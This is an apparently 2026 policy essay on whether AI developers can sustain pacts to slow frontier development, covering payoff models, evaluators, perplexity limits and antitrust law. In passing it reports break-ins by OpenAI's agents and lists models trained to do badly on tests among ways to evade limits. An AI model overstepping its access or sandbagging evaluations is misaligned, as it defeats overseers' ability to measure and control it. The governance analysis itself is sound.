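The treaty's fund for developing countries made the threat of a trade ban fairer. Barrett distinguishes free riders from countries that damage the environment but have little interest in protecting it. Sanctions might force the second group to act, but he thinks they should come with compensation. He also says the ban appears to conflict with the World Trade Organization's rule against discrimination, though no country had complained when he wrote in 1999.

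The case is weaker evidence for linkage than it looks because, according to Barrett, industrial countries had reason to ban these chemicals anyway. The ban also covered a fairly narrow group of products. A climate treaty would have to address emissions from almost everything countries trade, which Barrett considers impractical. AI falls somewhere in between because its software can spread easily but few companies make advanced chips.

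### What could AI developers offer one another?

The table compares the main candidates. In several cases, the developers themselves don't control the benefit.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can they exclude outsiders? | Would they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and threat information | Developers | Yes, until someone publishes or leaks it | Often not, because an outsider's accident could hurt them too |
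| Chips and cloud access | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments | Largely, for new frontier training | Probably, if other customers want the capacity or a government requires it |
| Government contracts | Governments | Yes, but private customers remain | Perhaps, if members offer equally good models |
| Insurance | Insurers | Partly, since a rich developer can cover its own losses | Yes, if outsiders are riskier to insure |
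| Legal safe harbours | Legislatures and regulators | Yes, if the law makes membership a condition | Yes, if the law leaves officials little discretion |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share threat information under a voluntary agreement, though few details are public. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Access to shared information is a limited reward for joining, because members that exclude an outsider also lose its reports of accidents and attacks.

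Computing power is a stronger incentive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could reserve cloud capacity for signatories, and a developer that left could lose access quickly. If demand exceeded supply, the cloud company would lose little, because it could sell the capacity to someone else. If it had capacity to spare, it would lose a customer, and the developer could move to another provider. The threat would have little effect on Google, which designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres.

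Governments can restrict the chips more widely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty would deny chips to outsiders and make a country that withdrew spend 12 months helping to neutralise its computing clusters, so it couldn't leave with everything it needed to race. Existing American export controls provide a weaker incentive to join a safety pact because they depend mainly on where a company is and who will use the chips, so a Chinese developer can't escape them by joining. To make chip access a reward for membership, the United States would have to offer to relax some controls for developers that joined, and it might be reluctant to do so.

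American procurement law generally calls for full and open competition, with exceptions, so a government agency would probably find it easier to require a safety practice of every bidder than to buy only from members of a private pact. An outsider could then win the contract by adopting the practice without joining, which would be good for safety but wouldn't enlarge the pact.

An insurer could charge members less if the pact reduced their expected losses, much as American nuclear plants pay less for insurance when they do well in the industry's peer reviews. The discount would have to reflect a real difference in risk, or a competing insurer could offer outsiders the same price. American insurers would also risk antitrust liability if they agreed to refuse outsiders, because the industry's partial exemption from federal antitrust law doesn't cover boycotts. Ordinary insurance covers only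 part of the harm from a catastrophe, so the discount might be small compared with the value of getting ahead of other developers.

A legal safe harbour could protect members from antitrust action or limit their liability. Felstead discusses the first kind, for companies that fear antitrust action if they cooperate on safety. It removes a legal risk of joining, but a developer that doesn't cooperate has no use for it. Limiting members' liability would reward them for joining, but it could make them less careful. The EU's AI Act offers a milder reward, because developers of the most capable models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. A developer that doesn't follow the code can show this in another way, so the reward is mainly simpler compliance.

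### The cost of withholding safety research

Safety research is the easiest benefit for developers to give one another and the most dangerous to withhold. In the base model, withholding a fairly small part would be enough to keep all five developers in the pact. If one left, the other four would produce 16 units of effort between them. Withholding a quarter of their results from the leaver would lower its payoff from 16.5 to 12.5, which is what it would get by staying.

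But if a developer left anyway, its models would be less safe without the research. Suppose each unit withheld lowered the payoff of each of the other four developers by 0.5 through a greater risk of accidents. Withholding four units would lower each of their payoffs from 9 to 7, and the public would face more risk too. The four would do better to share the research, and a developer thinking of leaving would know this.

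The threat to withhold safety methods would be more credible if withholding gave the four a commercial advantage worth more than 2 each. But they would then have a reason to keep a safety method from a rival even when sharing it would prevent accidents. Withholding does the most damage when safety depends on the least careful developer. If members kept a security method from an outsider and thieves then stole the outsider's model, the members would have contributed to the danger they formed the pact to prevent.

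Making outsiders wait for a result would do less damage than excluding them permanently. If the result is useful for a year before a better one replaces it, a three-month delay withholds about a quarter of its value. Members could still share urgent findings with outsiders immediately, such as a flaw that attackers were already using. They could also publish the method but help only members apply it, though a small developer might not be able to use it without help.

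The best benefits are those that members can withhold without making outsiders' models more dangerous. Government contracts come close, since losing one doesn't make a model less safe, although a developer short of money might cut its safety team. In some cases, exclusion itself reduces risk. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the treaty against oil pollution from ships, where coastal states had their own reason to bar tankers that broke its standards. A cloud company would have a similar reason to refuse to train an untested model. Denying an outsider all computing power could backfire if the outsider kept racing on a smaller budget and cut its safety tests first, so members could still offer it capacity for testing only.

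### Does linkage keep out new competitors?

A benefit that attracts developers to a pact can also give its members a reason to keep others out. Carraro and Siniscalco show how this can happen with shared research. Member countries gain an advantage from better technology, but the advantage shrinks as more competitors get it. Once the group reaches a certain size, members may do better to turn away countries that want to join.

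In the base model, suppose each member has a commercial advantage over each outsider that adds 2 to the member's payoff and takes 2 from the outsider's. With four members, the fifth developer gets 16.5 − 8 = 8.5 by staying out and would get 12.5 by joining. The members would welcome it, since their own payoffs would rise from 11 to 12.5. If the advantage were worth 4 instead, the outsider would get only 0.5 and would gain 12 by joining. But the four members would get 13 each by keeping it out and only 12.5 by admitting it. With the fifth developer excluded, the combined payoff of all five would be 52.5, compared with 62.5 in a full pact.

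The objection is therefore serious when the benefit is large and takes business from outsiders. It matters less for benefits that don't take business from anyone, such as a discount that reflects lower risk. Members can partly answer it by admitting any developer that meets published terms and by letting an independent body decide who qualifies. Otherwise, the largest developers could set requirements that only they can afford to meet and present them as safety rules.

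New companies may also need lighter duties. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to Nordhaus's climate club. Second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. This gives first-tier countries an extra reason to raise their price, because the second tier's price must rise with it. In his model, only the United States and the European Union form the first tier, but emission cuts are still four and a half times as large as without coordination, and a third of the efficient amount.

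In an AI pact, small developers could get most of the benefits of membership by running basic safety tests and reporting accidents. The largest developers would also limit how fast they develop AI and pay for joint research. Each developer's duties would have to depend on its models' capabilities as well as its revenue.

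## What if a member cheats without leaving?

A developer can stay in a pact while secretly ignoring its duties. Unlike a developer that leaves openly, it keeps benefiting from the others' full effort. In the full pact of five, a member gets 12.5 by complying and 16.5 by leaving. If it secretly drops to effort 1, it gets 20.5 until the other four find out. If the pact then collapses, everyone gets 4.5.

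### How quickly must the others find out?

Suppose the developers choose their effort every month. Let δ be the weight they put on a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now, and suppose the others discover any cheating after L months and abandon the pact for good. The months before the discovery then carry a share 1 − δ^L of the total weight, and the months after it carry δ^L. Compliance pays if

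12.5 ≥ 20.5·(1 − δ^L) + 4.5·δ^L,

which simplifies to δ^L ≥ ½. The cheat gains 8 a month until the discovery and loses 8 a month afterwards, so the later months have to count for at least half of the total.

The other members have six months to discover the cheating if δ is 0.9, 13 months if it is 0.95, and only three if it is 0.8. The number of members doesn't change these limits, because in a full pact of n developers the monthly gain from cheating and the monthly loss from a collapse are both (n − 1)²/2. A hundred developers could therefore hold together as easily as five, provided they all believed that the pact would collapse once cheating was discovered.

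If inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheater every month, one in nine is enough to deter cheating when δ is 0.9. Cheating would then last nine months on average, which is longer than the six-month limit on a fixed delay in detection. Random discovery deters more because it may come in the first month, when the cheater has gained little and has the most to lose. But if false alarms give an honest pact a 5% chance of collapsing each month, its members' average payoff falls from 12.5 to about 10.

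### Why the end of the race matters

δ reflects both how much a developer discounts next month's payoff and the chance that the pact will still matter then. An ordinary company might discount next month's payoff by 1% or less, so a δ of 0.9 would be very impatient if it reflected discounting alone. But a 9% chance each month that some developer gets so far ahead that the race is over is enough to lower δ from 0.99 to 0.9. If the chance is 20%, the others have only two months to discover cheating, and if it is 50%, even one month is too long.

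These chances may be realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, less than a year away. If that would end the race, an expected wait of a year means the race has about a one-in-twelve chance of ending each month. A pacing pact that worked would delay the end and so raise δ, but only for developers that expected it to work.

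A known end date would be worse than an uncertain one. Nobody has a reason to comply in the last month, so nobody has a reason to comply in the month before it, and so on back to the start. The cash deal between a leader and a laggard failed in the same way.

Cheating may also let a developer escape the punishment. Suppose it used the secret months to build a lead worth 8.5 a month after the collapse instead of 4.5. To deter it, the others would have to catch it within three months instead of six. If the lead was worth 12.5 or more, they could not deter it however quickly they caught it.

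### Would the others rather forgive?

A collapse also hurts the other four members, leaving them with 4.5 each. As when a developer refuses to join, they would do better to carry on without the cheat, which would give them 9 each, but the cheat would then be better off than if it had complied. Forgiving the cheat and starting again would give the other four 12.5 each. They have good reason to forgive, so a developer that expects this has no reason to comply.

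A pact is renegotiation-proof if the members would not all prefer to cancel a punishment when it comes due. Barrett imposed this requirement in his 1994 paper and again in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999). He found that large groups could then sustain full cooperation only when they had little to gain from it.

Barrett's all-or-nothing model shows why. Suppose cooperating takes 2.5 from a developer's payoff and adds 1 to every developer's, including its own. To give the other members a reason to punish a cheat, the pact requires the cheat to do penance by cooperating for a month while they stop. Each of them then gets 1. In a pact of k members, each would get k − 2.5 by forgiving the cheat, so they carry out the punishment only if k is 3 or less. With three members, a cheat gains 1.5 from a month of cheating and loses 2 from a month of penance, which is enough to deter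 cheating if δ is at least 0.75. The limit is therefore three members, as it is when developers decide only once.

Asheim, Froyn, Hovi and Menz (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, found that two agreements can do better than one. Suppose six developers form two pacts of three. If one cheats, only its two partners stop cooperating. They get 4 each by punishing the cheat and 3.5 by forgiving it, so all six developers can cooperate.

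A single pact could also limit the number of punishers. With five members, suppose only two stop cooperating while the cheat does penance. Those two get 3 each instead of the 2.5 they would get by forgiving, so they prefer to punish, and the cheat loses enough to be deterred. But the two innocent members that keep cooperating drop from 2.5 to 0.5, and they would willingly pay the punishers to call it off. This punishment is also odd for a pacing pact, because two more developers would race for a month to penalise one that had already done so.

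Fines avoid this problem, because the other members profit from collecting them. The fine needed to deter cheating depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed. In the base model with δ at 0.9, a fine of about 9 is enough if the others catch the cheat after one month. If they take six months, the fine must be about 71, or nearly six months of a compliant member's payoff. An outside trustee would probably have to hold that much in advance.

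### Evaluators inside the company

Rivals can study a model once its developer releases it, but by then the information is months old, and the developer may have stronger models that it uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

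In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He called them the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to having them whether or not its rivals did. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by mid-October.

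METR published its first findings from this work on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The findings came nearly four months after that date, which would be soon enough if a pact had six months to detect cheating, but too late if it had three. Later reviews may be faster, since METR now has people inside the company.

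A pact would also struggle to act when a breach is only plausible. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If a pact had set its limit at two, honest evaluators could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken it.

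The public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. In a pact, those developers are the ones the evidence has to convince. An evaluator can give them a verdict without the evidence, as METR did with its broadest conclusions, but then they have to trust the evaluator.

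OpenAI has allowed less. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of the promise. One of the four, the nonprofit Transluce, has six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer secretly breaking a pacing pact would probably keep its most advanced work in such internal models.

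Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. By early December, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that it might not reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Both groups kept the useful right to describe publicly what limited their work. A pact could treat refusing an evaluator access as a breach in itself, so that a cheating member could not gain time by stalling.

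### Counting computing power

Evaluators could also check how a company uses its computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests that American law might require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. A pact could adopt the same rule and have outside auditors check the shares.

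The auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, so the project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and give its rivals the benefit. Another loophole is that a customer could use a company's models to produce training data and send it back, so the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. According to the project, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the government imposed harsh penalties. A private pact has no such penalties, so it would depend more on its auditors.

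Auditors who rely on a company's records have to trust that the records are complete. In principle, chips could provide evidence that the company can't edit, such as a signed log of how much computing they have done. They might even be designed not to work in a large training run without a permit. Chip makers would have to build in these features, so the chips that developers already own might lack them. A log would show how much computing a company did, but not necessarily what it was for.

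### What should a pacing pact measure?

Computing power is an imperfect measure of progress because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a more direct measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well they predict text they haven't seen, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss.

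According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal source code, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these scores are natural logarithms, they are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 and 2 equally likely tokens, respectively. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

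Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, if both models were tested on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a shared dataset.

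Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

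OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though it has improved a great deal since. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would not have prevented most of the progress made in those years.

The base model can show how much a pact loses by measuring only half of what matters. Suppose a developer can slow down equally well in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, and the cost of slowing in each depends only on how much it slows there. If a full pact of five can enforce only the pretraining half, each member gets 8.5, midway between 4.5 without a pact and 12.5 with a complete one. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk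 of misaligned behaviour. If each member responded by giving up all restraint in reinforcement learning, its payoff would fall to 6.25.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could very easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that, but they might not be able to tell a subtler trick from an honest change of method. They could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

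Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period, promising not to use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for 14 days after training it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers this far too short, but a longer wait would be just as easy to check.

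| Measure | What an evaluator must see | How a member might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The pretrained model's results on a shared text | Worsen the score artificially, or shift work to reinforcement learning |
| Capability after all training | Unreleased models | Train the model to do badly on tests |
| Shares of computing power | Records of large computing jobs | Mislabel research, or obtain training data from a customer |
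| Waiting period | When training ended and how staff use the model | Describe capabilities research as something else |

A limit on perplexity could also make cheating more tempting over time. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a pacing regime, but they note that developers would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use fully. A company that broke the limit could then very quickly get to where it would have been without the limit. The longer the limit had lasted, the more a company could gain by cheating before anyone noticed, so a detection delay that was short enough in the first month might be too long a year later. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in training methods too, but a new idea would probably be harder for an evaluator to detect than a large training run.

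## Does competition law permit such pacts?

A pacing pact between rivals would be easier to keep if it limited their next models, appointed auditors to check those limits and set fines for breaking them. These features would also make it resemble a well-run cartel. Competition law can not only refuse to enforce such an agreement but also forbid it and let customers sue the companies that signed.

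In the base model, any expected legal cost would cause one member to leave a pact of three, and a cost above 0.5 per member would also end a pact of two. More ambitious pacts would probably face higher costs, because damages depend on how much customers lose.

### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing, dividing up a market and, usually, restricting output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could count as an output restriction, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

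Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and developers could argue that a safety pause is such an arrangement. But a safety justification might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a badly built bridge also endangers people who never hired an engineer.

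The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring cases. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and can recover three times their losses.

### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

The table sorts the tools by legal risk. The ratings mostly follow Felstead's analysis, except for payments, which he doesn't rate.

| Tool | Likely treatment | Risk |
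|---|---|---|
| A pause that a statute requires | Compliance with the law, not a conspiracy | Very low |
| One developer pausing on its own | No agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply | Very low |
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | Low, unless they reveal prices or release plans |
| Common safety tests | Rule of reason | Low |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, whose results trigger pauses for everyone | Unclear | Considerable |
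| Agreed limits on pace | Possibly illegal per se | High |
| Paying a rival to hold back | Probably illegal per se | Highest |

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also make it legally risky. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting all help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be safer in court but easier to break. The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a leading rival and start helping it has a similar problem. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

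Competition law treats joint research more favourably. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires US courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict product distribution, so it may not help a pacing pact. European law also favours joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation that describes new products and "a quicker launch" of them as expected benefits for consumers. That reasoning could support a shared safety laboratory, but it counts against a pact to slow launches.

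The American agencies also used to presume, under guidelines from 2000, that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. With five developers, only a pact of two would have qualified, and in the base model such a pact captures 18% of the possible gain. Competition law most readily allows pacts that leave many rivals outside, but these pacts achieve the least.

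### Paying a rival to hold back

Side payments might stabilise a larger pact, but they would weaken its legal position. The leading case on payments for delay is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, a drug company, had a patent on a testosterone gel and sued Actavis and others for trying to sell generic versions. To settle, Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies described the money as payment for services, such as promoting Solvay's gel to doctors. The FTC argued that those services had little value and that Solvay was really paying for delay.

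A lower court had dismissed the case because the delay didn't outlast the patent. The Supreme Court revived it but refused to presume that such deals are illegal. It told courts to apply the rule of reason and ask how large the payment is, how it compares with the cost of continuing the lawsuit, and whether it paid for anything else of value. A large payment with no other explanation suggests that the two sides are sharing monopoly profits.

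Developers would be in a weaker position than Solvay, whose patent might have kept Actavis out lawfully. No developer has a right to stop rivals from training a better model, and without one, paying a competitor to stay away is usually illegal per se. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that sold bar exam courses agreed that one would leave Georgia to the other in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to over $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

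A developer could instead pay in computing power or licences. This would be easier to defend if the recipient gave something of equal value in return, such as safety testing. But a fair price for testing doesn't compensate the recipient for slowing down. To keep a reluctant developer in a pact, the others have to pay it more than its services are worth, and courts applying *Actavis* look for that excess.

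### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They brought a class action under section 1 of the Sherman Act and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The alleged victims include paying subscribers, Scripps News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

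The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's September essay on pacing as an offer. In it, he wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

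The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to. Under *Professional Engineers*, a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove an agreement. Felstead notes that courts don't treat tacit coordination as a violation of section 1, so four companies that each decided to slow down after hearing the others might not have broken the law. Lehane's statement is more damaging because it describes direct contact, but companies can work together for weeks on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to develop their models. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the slowdown. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

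If the plaintiffs' theory is right, any developers that published matching conditional promises to slow down, not just these four defendants, would be making an agreement in public.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and in October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted the companies' sincerity in September because they were asking for antitrust exemptions and more safety regulation at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

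Congress had a narrower proposal before the September statements. Senators secured a limited exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of this year's negotiations, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two kinds of conduct:

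- sharing information or assistance to deal with a listed AI security risk
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, after written notice to the DOJ

The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, theft by hostile states, and AI self-improvement that could lead to one of the other dangers. A pacing pact could therefore qualify, but the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They would raise this defence after someone sued them, so they could still face years of litigation.

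The bill's limits also affect the methods that might hold a pact together. Its protection for sharing doesn't extend to boycotts, so members that withheld research to punish an outsider could be taking a risk. The bill doesn't mention paying a rival to slow down, and it is unclear whether a court would treat such a payment as part of a protected agreement. The government could also block a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI in the hands of China, so evidence of heavy leakage to Chinese developers might be enough to justify blocking a delay.

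Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and the agencies haven't issued new guidelines either. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation.

### Does the law need to change?

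Most of those experts, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed an exemption. Some thought that the rule of reason could already separate real safety work from collusion, or that developers could work through a standards body. The most common view was that the agencies should explain how they would apply the law, for example by answering companies' requests for advance review. One contributor said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

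This position seems right for shared findings and common tests, and Felstead also expects that most such work would survive a challenge. It is much weaker for pacing, because *Professional Engineers* may prevent a court from weighing safety against lost competition. One of the Chamber's contributors made this objection but still preferred guidance to an exemption. Guidance doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who brought *Buist*.

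Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by two advocates from the Law Reform Institute, makes the fullest case for a narrow exemption. The institute advised the bill's sponsors. The advocates report that in-house lawyers are blocking even useful conversations. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. Advance review by the agencies often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security flaw. The advocates also point to cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress still had to pass an exemption the following year.

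Their evidence shows that companies cite antitrust law, but not how much more they would cooperate without it. The two advocates accept that competition and personal rivalries also hinder cooperation. A developer that would rather free ride has an incentive to use antitrust law as an excuse. An exemption would remove the legal risk of joining a pact, but the limit of three in the base model applies even without that risk.

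Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption. He suggests amending the 1993 research law to allow pauses in response to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supports new agency guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but also the least likely to be enacted soon.

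Critics of the companies object to the request itself, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. There is a sound economic reason for suspicion. Developers that slow down together can spend less on training without losing customers to one another, and they would save that money even if AI were perfectly safe. Their willingness to sign therefore doesn't prove that they are worried about safety. The government's complaint about moats is less convincing for a simple slowdown, which would make it easier for newcomers to catch up. It is more convincing if the leaders also get rules that only they can afford to follow.

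The July bill partly addresses this objection by requiring companies to prove their purpose. But it would keep their notices to the DOJ secret, so customers and smaller rivals couldn't check whether a delay matched the danger. Publishing a summary of each notice, without the security details, would make the exemption harder to abuse.

An exemption would also have to last. The bill's sponsors modelled theirs on a 2015 cybersecurity law that is now in force only under a temporary extension, which expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Industry groups want Congress to extend the law through 2035. An exemption with a fixed expiry date would give a pact a known end, which would weaken compliance well before that date.

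## What do experiments and earlier pacts show?

The limit of three comes from a model in which players care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested that model on people, mostly students playing for small sums. Two American industries have also tried pacts, and companies resemble AI developers more closely than students or states do.

The table gives the results of the main experiments on coalition size. In the last two rows, the averages cover only rounds in which a coalition formed.

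| Game | Players | Members predicted | Average members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members do what is best for them jointly | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Members do half as much | 10 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Members' lowest proposal binds them all | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |
| All-or-nothing contributions, low return | 10 | 4 | 3.5 |
| All-or-nothing contributions, high return | 10 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Unanimous vote to go ahead, low return | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
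| Unanimous vote to go ahead, high return | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

### The base model with real players

The first three rows come from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010). The payoffs match those of the base model except in scale. Students in Magdeburg played ten paid rounds in fixed groups of ten. In each round they decided whether to join a coalition. In the first version, the computer then made members contribute whatever was best for them jointly.

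Coalitions were close to the predicted size of three members but did little good. In the base model's units, average effort was 2.4 with a coalition and 2.5 in groups that could not form one. Both figures are above the theory's predictions (1.6 and 1) but far below 10, the best level for the group. But effort declined over time in the groups without a coalition, and the groups with one did better in the last five rounds.

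The second version tested the argument that modest terms attract more members. Halving members' duties attracted no additional members, and average effort fell to 1.7. In the third version, members saw how many had joined, then each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. This attracted about five members and raised average effort to 3. Larger coalitions set less demanding terms, close to the level that would, in theory, hold a coalition of that size together.

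So modest terms did help, but only when the members chose them. In the published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) describe this as a trade-off between participation and commitment. Developers might therefore do better to sign first and settle the terms afterwards, although the most reluctant signatory would then set the terms for everyone. Switching to majority voting may not help overall, since *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) finds no significant difference in total welfare between unanimity and two kinds of majority vote.

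### Do higher stakes shrink a coalition?

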